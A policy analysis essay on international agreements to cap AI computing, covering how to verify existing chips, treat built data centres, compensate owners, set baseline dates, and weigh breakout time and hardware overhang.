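The right measure depends on what a government fears. If it fears falling behind a rival's economy or armed forces, the share of chips that are hidden matters more, because a rival hiding 1 per cent of the world's computing power could add little to the AI services it already runs openly. If it fears a single model that could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, the absolute number of hidden chips matters more. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about losing control, so their reply fits their aim. A government worried mostly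 about competition could reasonably accept a less complete search.

The argument for waiting also assumes that companies will keep adding chips quickly. If an agreement halted chip production, hidden chips' share of the total would stay the same, or grow if chips at monitored sites wore out faster. Ignoring existing chips therefore makes most sense under an agreement that tracks new chips but doesn't limit how many chips companies can buy.

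Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The United States could order American companies to register their chips, but China would still be suspicious. Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared chips.

### Checking existing chips without closing the site

A complete shutdown is the easiest limit to verify, because inspectors can always confirm that a data centre is switched off, but it is also the most expensive for the owner. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to power down any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Better checks would let a finished site earn more from permitted uses, which would reduce the owner's loss from a limit and give it less reason to oppose the agreement.

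The table compares the main methods, using Scher and Thiergart's assessment from November 2024.

| Method | Can it work with existing chips? | What it could establish | Readiness in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Yes | The declared chips are present and have not left | Ready, if inspectors have access |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Yes | The chips did what their owner declared | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
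| Restricting connections between groups of chips | Yes | The groups cannot efficiently train one model together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Yes, once developed | The chip's memory matches its declared work | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Remote location reports | With an added processor, or in new chips | The chip's approximate location | Probably needs better protection against tampering |

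Repeating declared work is part of a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner keeps a record of everything the chips do, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a banned run. Under a strict cap, this is hardest at the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours on H100s. If the cap were set at that level, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the 87.6 million chip-hours that a site with 10,000 H100s has in a year. A site the size of Colossus 2 could finish the run in 37 minutes, so they would have to account for almost the entire year. Under a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, a banned run would take about 7 per cent of the year at the larger site, and the smaller site could not complete one within a year.

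Physical restrictions avoid some of this difficulty. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the rest of the data centre. Text is small enough to pass through a slow connection, so the owner could still sell inference. Training across many sets would be impractical because the chips would have to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need access to the site but not to the owner's code. However, a single set of 128 H100s could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so under the strictest cap the sets would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to check them more than once a year.

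A secure processor could give inspectors more detail. It would sit beside the AI chip, inside a case that destroyed the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it could communicate with. The estimate of less than two years dates from November 2024, so one version could be ready by now if developers started immediately, but there is little sign that they have finished. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that remote checks were still at an early stage, and Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026 that methods for tracking new chips and monitoring known ones were not final.

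Location reports would rely on how quickly a chip answered messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answered within 10 milliseconds could be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and the result would be reliable only if nobody could copy the key to another device. The method could show that a chip was in roughly the right region without revealing its building, which might make it more acceptable to armed forces.

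Nvidia's chips already offer "confidential computing", which can ensure that a machine runs only code that both sides have approved while keeping each side's data private. This could let one country test another's model without obtaining a copy. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

Software updates could bring other controls to existing chips much sooner. Aguirre thinks updates could meet many of the requirements in his proposal, but that a robust, long-term solution would need changes to later generations of chips. Scher and colleagues object that owners could decline to install the updates, so inspectors would still have to know where the chips were.

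If every new chip had reliable controls built in from today and capacity kept growing at its recent rate, about 85 per cent of world capacity would have them after two years. If companies instead added the same amount of capacity each year, the share would be only 55 per cent. Owners of existing sites would meanwhile have to accept retrofits and frequent inspections or switch off their unverified chips. They could therefore face the most disruptive checks on chips they bought before anyone had agreed on verification requirements.

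## What could a cap do about data centres that already exist?

A cap could leave existing data centres alone, restrict how their owners use them, or close some. Each option puts the loss on different people, and some also change which country is ahead.

### Two countries and four caps

Suppose country A has 75 units of AI computing capacity and country B has 15. The table compares four caps against having no agreement, assuming that nobody retires any chips.

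| Rule | A | B | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's level | 75 | 15 | 5:1 | 90 |
| Both cut by 20% | 60 | 12 | 5:1 | 72 |
| Equal cap of 50, once B has built up to it | 50 | 50 | 1:1 | 100 |
| Each adds 10 a year, after three years | 105 | 45 | 2.3:1 | 150 |
| No agreement, both grow 2.6-fold a year, after three years | 1,320 | 260 | 5:1 | 1,580 |

A freeze doesn't idle any working chips, but it makes A's lead permanent. The 20 per cent cut keeps the same ratio and takes 15 units from A and 3 from B. Owners could give up their oldest chips first, which would reduce the loss. If capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, chips more than about 20 months old make up only 20 per cent of it.

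The equal cap strands 25 of A's units and lets B add 35, so the world total can rise. A could recover part of its loss by selling the surplus chips to B. The United States would be unlikely to sell surplus chips to China, given its export controls.

If each country could add 10 units a year, the total after three years would be about 90 per cent lower than with no agreement, even though the limit looks lenient. Chip makers would bear most of that loss, while owners of existing sites would keep everything they have. A would still be 60 units ahead of B, but its lead would be smaller in relative terms.

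The result also depends on whether replacement chips count as additions. If they do, and chips last five years, each country can eventually hold only the 50 units it added in the previous five years. A's lead then disappears without anyone closing a working site.

Negotiators could also treat existing sites in ways that don't involve a national total.

| Treatment of existing sites | Who loses most | What it prevents | What inspectors must check |
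|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt them | Chip makers and owners of unfinished sites | Large new sites | When each site opened and what its owner has changed since |
| Freeze total capacity | Chip makers and the country that is behind | Growth | All chips in both countries |
| Cut capacity proportionally | Owners of the chips that must go | Growth and some present use | All chips, and the removal of the surplus |
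| Set an equal cap | The country with more | A permanent lead | All chips, and the removal of A's surplus |
| Cap additions | Chip makers | Rapid growth | New chips, from the factory onwards |
| Restrict training, permit inference | Leading developers and the companies that rent chips to them | More capable models | What the chips are doing |
| Move chips to monitored sites | Owners of small clusters | Secret training on known chips | The location of every cluster above a set size |
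| Close sites and pay the owners | Taxpayers and users | Any use of those sites | That the sites stay closed and nobody replaces them elsewhere |

Exempting existing sites is much weaker than freezing capacity, because owners can refit them with newer chips. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 per cent a year. If both countries refitted every exempt site after three years, without using more power or opening new sites, A would have about 206 units and B about 41. A's lead would grow from 60 units to 165.

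### How much could switch from training to inference?

A rule that bans large training runs but allows inference would cost data centre owners little if they can find other work for their chips. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on computing for inference in 2025 and about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research, or about 60 per cent of the total.

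Research and development takes a lower share of AI computing worldwide, because most chips do other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If all five divided their computing as Anthropic did, their research and development would take less than 30 per cent of world capacity. Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates that inference takes about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from one-third in 2023. The firm had predicted this shift, so its figure needs some caution, but it is roughly consistent with the estimate of less than 30 per cent for research and development.

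Suppose 30 per cent of A's 75 units do research and development. A training cap would not stop all of that work, but if it did, owners could move those 22.5 units to inference, which would increase A's inference capacity by 43 per cent. Total capacity has recently been growing by that much every four and a half months, and customers were still short of chips in early 2026. Owners might have to accept lower prices for a while, but few chips would stay idle for long.

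A cap might save a developer money at first. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. With the same revenue and no training costs, it would have lost about $1.1 billion. The saving depends on whether Anthropic's contracts let it stop renting the chips. If they do, the cloud company would have to find another customer for them. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to find one.

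A cap would also let companies sell existing models for longer, since no rival could release a much better one. But customers have been buying more AI partly because it keeps improving. If models stopped improving, demand might grow too slowly to fill the converted data centres.

Switching in the other direction is harder for some developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, some developers' models run on computing capacity that belongs to other firms, and the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. This would hinder a developer that wanted to break a training ban, though a government could order both companies to make the switch.

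Converting data centres from training to inference only saves money while the existing models are safe to run. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a handful can run it. If a model were dangerous simply to run, states might have to switch off even very small clusters, and owners would lose the inference revenue that made the training cap affordable.

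### What one draft treaty does with existing chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let most existing chips keep running. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place and in private ownership if its owner could make it secure enough. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to shared facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely. Many companies already rent computing this way, so the main costs would be the move and the downtime.

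Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment might make the agreement look unfair.

The 120-day deadline does not fit the proposal's own timetable, under which countries are expected to register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Shared facilities might also need more space before they could take in other owners' chips.

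Owners could keep running today's models but could not train new ones with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at $10^{23}$ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded the main limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and developers had published many of them. States can't stop people from using those models, but they may be able to stop anyone from improving them much.

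Chip production could continue wherever inspectors can track it. The United States and China, which would run the agreement, could also cap annual production at a level that allowed for replacements and modest growth. Chip sales between members would normally get approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply a country for many years after that country leaves the agreement.

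### How the limits compare

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a higher training limit, combined with production quotas and a chip registry. Koopmanschap and Barten compare both plans with Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues. Some of these proposals limit computing speed as well as the total computation used in training. In the table, "regulated" means the owner needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

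| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Speed regulated above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ | No limit | 16 H100s, or about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{17}$ |
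| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{18}$ |

Even the highest training limit, $10^{27}$ FLOP, would affect the largest existing sites. The Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle has an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents and could reach that limit in about 35 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. It could reach a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 51 minutes, so its size would be almost useless for training under that limit.

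A speed limit can require changes to an existing site. A limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the usual training precision, and New Carlisle has roughly eight times that capacity. If the limit applied to the whole site, the owner would have to shut down or move most of the chips. The owner could instead divide the site and keep selling inference if the limit applied to each group of chips working together.

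The highest and lowest training limits differ by a factor of 1,000, but better training methods could make up that difference. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would therefore match one of today's $10^{27}$ FLOP runs after a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two years at the faster one.

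Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have experts revise the limit regularly. The experts could lower it whenever a model reached the same test scores with less computation than earlier ones. This would keep the limit useful, but data centre owners would not know how much training they could do in three years' time, and might demand compensation for each reduction.

Some international proposals would also build limits into the hardware, such as chips that count their own operations or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these proposals depend on tools that nobody has yet made reliable enough for governments to use. Until then, enforcing a training limit on existing chips depends mostly on inspectors.

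### Keeping the chips shortens breakout time

Chips that are running inference today can start a forbidden training run soon after a government decides to break the agreement. The breakout time is roughly

$$B = D + \frac{C}{N \times s}$$

where $D$ is the delay before the chips can start, $C$ is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips and $s$ is the useful speed of each. A million H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would finish a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 29 days. If the country had first cut its chips by 20 per cent, the run would take 36 days. A cut that cost owners a fifth of their hardware would give other countries only one more week to respond.

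Destroying the chips would do much more, because it would increase $D$. A country that still had working factories might need half a year to replace tens of thousands of chips, and longer to replace a million. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding could take a decade or more if states dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. They still prefer to keep the chips, because existing AI services are valuable and they believe inspectors could detect violations in time. Their plan depends heavily on that belief, which nobody has tested.

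The withdrawal rules in Scher and colleagues' draft are meant to deal with breakout. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment. The United States would lose far more by complying with these rules than by joining. The rules would also be very hard to enforce, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

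Other proposals would increase the delay without destroying anything. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, require several countries to keep renewing each chip's licence, or put important sites in third countries. Owners would keep their revenue while the agreement lasted. But a government might be reluctant to let a rival switch off services its hospitals use, particularly during an unrelated dispute.

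*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if countries stop developing better AI but keep adding chips. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after two years of growth in computing capacity, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has more chips.

The leader can deter cheating by paying for more monitoring, but the less time it has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the benefit of cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months. The model draws on an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years, longer than cooperation lasts in either case.

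In this model, the catch-up time shrinks as capacity grows, so freezing capacity would keep it from shrinking further. A cap that made the two countries' capacity more equal would shorten the catch-up time. If the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The equal cap of 50 would therefore leave A less time to respond if B cheated, though it may look fairest to B.

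Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. In the example, capacity doubles every six months, which is faster than it has grown recently. If capacity grew more slowly, the agreement would last longer.

### What should owners receive?

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips, or let owners keep them and offer cheap electricity at monitored sites. Under their proposal, governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody could secretly repair them. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Leaving chips in private hands and restricting how owners use them would probably cost the government less, though owners might still sue.

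The amount depends heavily on how a government values an old site. Suppose the data centre from the earlier example, which cost 10 to build, earns a surplus that falls by a third each year but totals 11 over five years.

| Possible payment after three years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original cost | 10 |
| Value in the accounts, if the owner spreads the cost evenly over five years | 4 |
| Surplus the site can still earn | 2.1 |

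Paying the original cost would give the owner almost five times what it loses by closing. It would also repeat the sunk cost fallacy at public expense by basing the payment on past spending. Paying only the remaining surplus would leave the owner no worse off, but the government would have to predict future rents, which the owner has an incentive to exaggerate. An auction like Germany's for coal plants could help, since owners would compete to accept the lowest payment for closing, but it would work less well where five companies own most of the chips.

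If the site could still earn 1.5 from inference, the owner would lose only 0.6 under a training cap. A government with a limited budget could therefore compensate far more owners if it restricted training than if it closed sites.

If a government offered more than the market price for chips, people would also buy new ones just to sell them to it. Paying owners every year to keep chips idle would encourage them to keep old machines they would otherwise have scrapped, much as credits for destroying the greenhouse gas HFC-23 encouraged factories to keep producing it. A single payment for verified destruction avoids both problems if it covers only chips bought before a fixed date.

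### Which date should count?

Any cap based on existing capacity needs a date for measuring that capacity. If countries expect that date to fall at the end of the talks, they have a reason to build while they negotiate. Suppose A expands by 25 per cent during the talks, from 75 units to about 94. A 20 per cent cut then takes it back to 75. At recent growth rates, that expansion would take A less than three months.

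A freeze also rewards early building, because each unit built beforehand raises the country's allowance for as long as the freeze lasts. An equal cap of 50 would not reward it, because A would have to shut anything it added and B would be allowed 50 whether or not it had built anything.

Negotiators could prevent a rush to build by freezing capacity at its level on a past date, but this becomes expensive when capacity is growing quickly. With growth of 2.6-fold a year, A had only about 29 units a year ago. A freeze at that level would strand A's 46 newest and most valuable units, almost twice as many as the equal cap of 50 would strand.

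A cheaper solution is to announce the cut-off date as soon as talks begin, before anyone has agreed on the size of the cap. Owners who build afterwards would know the risk and have a weaker claim to compensation. The Montreal Protocol used a similar cut-off for factories under construction. But companies will ignore the announcement if they doubt the talks will succeed, or expect to be powerful enough to change the date by the time the talks end.

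The announcement also has to specify what must happen by that date. If ordering the chips is enough, companies can sign large contracts in advance or backdate them. Delivery is harder to fake, since inspectors could check manufacturers' records, but requiring it would exclude undelivered chips that a company has already promised to pay for. Requiring the chips to be running would penalise owners whose grid connections were late.

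No baseline date would stop a country from hiding chips, because it does not need an allowance for chips it hides. Barnett warns that governments expecting a global ban might stockpile chips to keep some AI capacity that nobody monitors. Tracking chip production before the agreement starts would do more to prevent this.

Under a freeze, countries would also have a reason to overstate how many working chips they have. A company could list dead or obsolete chips as working, receive an allowance for them and later replace them with new ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working to make chips harder to hide, but under a capacity freeze the same rule would set the baseline too high. Inspectors would need to test a sample of chips before giving their owners an allowance.

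## Is it better to agree early, or to build first and bargain later?

A cut-off date can discourage owners from building during negotiations, but governments also have to decide when to start negotiating. At recent growth rates, if they waited a year, there would be 2.6 times as much computing capacity to negotiate over. Some writers see that as a reason to start soon. Others expect the country that has built the most to get the best terms, and some would refuse binding limits at any date.

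### The case for agreeing early

Scher and colleagues want governments to act soon because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. A government that plans to stop just short of the danger might learn only afterwards that it has gone too far, and it would then have to restrict inference as well as training.

They also think large secret AI facilities run by states probably don't exist yet. As governments come to see AI as vital to their security, some may build them, and rivals would then have less reason to believe each other's declarations.

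Uneven progress in training methods adds to the risk of waiting. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' usual progress in one step. If progress were steady, governments could see a cap becoming too loose, but another jump like that might come without warning.

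The strength of this argument depends on how likely and how close the danger seems. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and they accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead. A government that thought the danger was decades away would see little benefit in making those sacrifices. Scher and colleagues also judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree.

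### Halting growth in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Project, the research group that produced the scenario Gan's model draws on, also has a model that forecasts AI progress. Informal runs of this model compare two dates for halting growth in the computing used for AI research and training, with input values preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the project. An "automated coder" is an AI system that can do all software engineering by itself, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.

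| When computing stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A halt in 2027 would delay the automated coder by about nine years, compared with about one year for a halt in 2029. No government is negotiating a halt, so there will almost certainly not be one in 2027.

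The result depends on what drives research. The model's users assume that computing for experiments now grows about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, and that both will slow by 2030. Ten times as much computing raises research effort 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much labour raises it only about threefold. Over the next few years, computing therefore multiplies research effort by about 1.4 a year and labour by about 1.15. Computing's share of the growth is

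$$\frac{\log 1.4}{\log 1.4 + \log 1.15} \approx 0.7$$

so without new chips, research effort would grow at about 30 per cent of its normal rate.

A halt slows progress gradually, because researchers keep all the chips they already have. Over the 12 years from 2027 to 2039, methods improve at roughly half their normal speed on average. Training runs also stop growing, so overall progress slows about fourfold. In 2029 the automated coder is only about 14 months away, so a halt then has little time to take effect.

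A halt stops new computing from being added but leaves installed chips running, so a country that acts in 2027 mainly has to cancel orders. If it waited until 2029 and research computing tripled each year, returning to the 2027 level would mean shutting down eight-ninths of that computing. On the model's assumptions, this would immediately make research about 2.4 times slower, but it would strand a huge amount of nearly new equipment, and researchers would keep whatever they had discovered in the meantime.

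These numbers depend heavily on when an automated coder is expected to arrive. If it were not due until 2040, a halt in 2029 would still come early, and the two dates would differ much less. The runs leave out AI systems that design better chips, which probably makes them slightly understate the effect of a halt. They also leave out secret projects, which would make a halt less effective.

### The case for building first

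A country with more chips has more to offer in a negotiation and less to fear if the talks fail. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the United States to tighten export controls to keep the largest possible lead over China. He also wants an AI safety agreement that would constrain China's development and place "modest constraints" on American AI, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). China would have reason to accept such terms only if it expected to be worse off without them.

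Anthropic also wants the United States to defend its lead in chips, and expects AI that could transform society by 2028. It competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in export controls. Its chief executive has also called for companies to coordinate their pace. Defending the lead is compatible with coordinating pace if the lead gives American companies time to slow down.

Being ahead makes it safer for a country to negotiate, but also less urgent. A lead is useful in negotiations only if the country ahead is willing to give something up. Trump may be willing to talk to China because the United States is ahead, but he has also cited that lead as a reason not to open American work to a rival.

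Other people expect a deal once the two sides are roughly equal, because neither can then hope to win the race easily. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. China would also have less reason to object to a freeze if it had as much computing capacity as the United States.

In Gan's model of a pause, equality could make an agreement harder to keep. A follower that learns mostly by copying slows down as it approaches a paused leader, because there is less left to copy. One that relies on its own research doesn't slow down, so the leader has less time to respond to cheating. If the two are already equal, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is of little use. In Gan's example, if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage,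 cooperation can last for 12.4 months, compared with 18.9 in the main example. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation can't begin.

In this model, it does help if the two countries expect to share power equally should both survive. The more power the follower expects to hold, the more it gains from avoiding a catastrophe. In the main example, each side would have half of the control over the outcome. If the leader would have 55 per cent instead, cooperation lasts only 10.8 months. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a leader might make an agreement last longer by offering its rival a fairer share of the benefits than by letting it catch up.

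### Will later negotiators know more?

The best reason to wait may be that negotiators would learn which systems are dangerous and which limits work. Early rules on poison gas and submarines failed partly because lawmakers guessed wrong about how militaries would use these weapons.

Information helps a government only if the government can still act on it. Take the data centre that costs 10 to build and earns 11. Suppose limiting it is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing to the country, and the country will learn which after a year. The table compares the country's choices against a baseline of building the site and never limiting it, and ignores the cost of a year's delay.

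| Choice | Gain if the limit is worth 10 | Gain if it is worth nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the limit now | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Wait a year without building, then decide | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Build now, then decide | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to agree is the best choice only if the country also delays construction. A country that has already built the site would lose 11 by closing it, so it keeps the site open even after learning that the limit is worth 10. It would close the site only if the limit turned out to be worth more than 11.

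This example favours a temporary stop to construction over a permanent limit or building first. However, researchers may need bigger data centres to find out what is dangerous, because some abilities might appear only in larger models. The more this is true, the less a country would learn during the stop.

Gan also finds that an agreement could come too early for the threat of punishment to work. In the model, a country can punish cheating only by restarting its own development. Under the risks in the AI Futures scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would rather let the cheater continue than join such a race, so the threat doesn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable. This is a reason to do safety research before relying on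 the threat, and more data centres would help only if they were used for that research.

### The case against binding limits at any date

Timing hardly matters to some opponents of an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty would bind only one side. American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in models and chips. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to American data centres.

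The think tank R Street supports talks but opposes signing anything. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a treaty can hurt the countries that honour it in two ways. Another party may leave openly, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, after the others have designed their navies around the limits. Or it may cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. R Street thinks both risks are high for AI because AI has no measure comparable to naval tonnage. A model's parameter count reveals little about what it can do.

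That objection is weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count if they can find them. Limits would also not clearly favour China if both sides complied. A freeze at present levels would preserve a large American lead, although a low training cap would remove most of the advantage of having more chips. The claim that any limit would help China therefore depends heavily on China cheating undetected.

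Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of evasion also creates a problem for their own policy. They describe a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that tried to use restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States can't track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, it will also struggle to keep them from China. Better tracking would make both policies more practical.

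One article reports estimates that America's control over crucial technology has a "half-life" of five to ten years. If that is right, the United States may have more bargaining power now than it will later. That would favour an early deal for anyone who thinks China might comply. The figure needs checking because, according to a note in the article, an AI model largely wrote the section containing it.

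Sunk investment plays almost no part in these arguments. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably oppose a treaty even if the United States had built no data centres, so compensating owners would not change their minds, but better evidence that inspectors could catch cheating might.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause in training could make later progress more sudden if companies keep adding chips. When the pause ended, they could use all the new hardware at once. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

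The objection applies directly to "Plan A", the strategy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Under this plan, an agreement between the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. The two governments would hold back research into better methods while computing capacity continued to grow.

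Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that capacity would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes the final surge in AI progress about five times faster. In general, if capacity grows by a factor $g$ during the pause,

$$\text{speed-up} = 5^{\log_{10} g}$$

If the agreement collapsed in 2033, a surge that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it could take less than a day.

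A limit on chip production changes this a great deal. The next table applies the same formula to several ways capacity could grow during a three-year pause.

| Capacity during the pause | Growth over three years | Speed-up if the pause collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | None |
| Countries A and B each add 10 units a year to their total of 90 | 1.7-fold | 1.4 times |
| Growth continues at 2.6-fold a year | 18-fold | 7 times |
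| Forethought's estimate for Plan A | 100-fold | 25 times |

The size of the jump also depends on how much research speeds up with more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that four times as much computing only doubles research speed at a given level of AI ability. On that assumption, a 100-fold increase in computing would make research 10 times faster instead of 25.

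Gan also describes a way to restart without a jump. A lab that normally gives a share $x_0$ of its chips to research could follow its original path $\tau$ years late by using only

$$x_\tau = x_0 \, g^{-\tau}$$

where $g$ is now the yearly growth in capacity. If the lab normally used half its chips and capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, then after a one-year delay it would need only 19 per cent. The rest could serve customers or do safety research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab that does safety research first and then follows this path has an 8 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

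Forethought also acknowledges that extra chips could make AI safer if companies used them for safety research. But somebody has to enforce the limit on the share used for other research. If the agreement collapses, that limit is likely to end too, just when there are the most chips to misuse. As the stock of chips grows, its owners would also have more to gain from ending the pause.

Plan A would reduce the danger by letting each country disable or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* prefers a variant called "Plan A*", which would restrict the supply of chips and let research into methods continue. The participant personally estimates that this could often gain 15 to 30 years. The variant would also impose larger losses on chip makers.

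Even a complete halt to chip production would leave some overhang. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, computing may keep getting cheaper whether or not companies pause their most advanced AI. If chip designers continued to improve performance per dollar by 49 per cent a year, each dollar would buy about seven times as much computing after five years. But companies would still have to make and install the new chips, which would give other countries some months to react, whereas under Plan A the chips would already be running.

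*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly managed pause could leave the world worse off because of extra chips and lost political support, though a simple slowdown would probably still be better than no slowdown. On the evidence so far, the overhang objection is a good argument against pausing training while capacity grows freely, but a much weaker one against a pause that also limits chip production.

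### Data centres in allied countries

Building American data centres in allied countries could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. A host government can watch what happens on its territory, so American companies would find it harder to break a limit secretly. Allies that share in the benefits of AI may also be more willing to support common rules. Plan A would go further and put some new sites in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new capacity without attacking its home territory.

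But each new host, such as the Gulf states, would have its own industry to protect. China would probably count the allies' capacity as American. If country A froze its capacity at 75 units while its allies added 20, country B would face 95 units and might refuse to stay at 15.

Data centres in allied countries could also shorten the time gained by a deal between only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next most advanced country would reach the two countries' level in perhaps a couple of years. A country with large data centres and the staff to run them could catch up sooner.

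Much therefore depends on whether hosts accept the rules before construction. The United States could make inspections and location reports a condition of its chip export licences. A host that wants the chips has good reason to agree, but once its site is running, it could demand much more in return for accepting the same conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that all NATO members sign together with China, in which case the agreement would cover most allied sites from the start.

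### Three clocks

Governments don't have to prepare verification, register chips and impose caps at the same time. Delay affects each of them differently.

| Step | Cost to owners | Effect of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare verification | Very low | Delays any limit that depends on it |
| Register chips | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | Leaves many more chips to find |
| Impose a cap | Lost earnings, depending on the cap | Puts more equipment at stake, but may improve the rules |

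The case for starting early is strongest for verification. In Gan's main example, cooperation falls from 18.9 months to 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its own development after discovering cheating, and to 10.9 if it needs two. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes an agreement impossible from the start. These results come from a model with invented inputs, but work on verification would be useful even without a treaty, because better tracking would also help enforce export controls. Governments can begin this work before deciding whether they want a cap, though the hold-up problem could lead them to invest too little.

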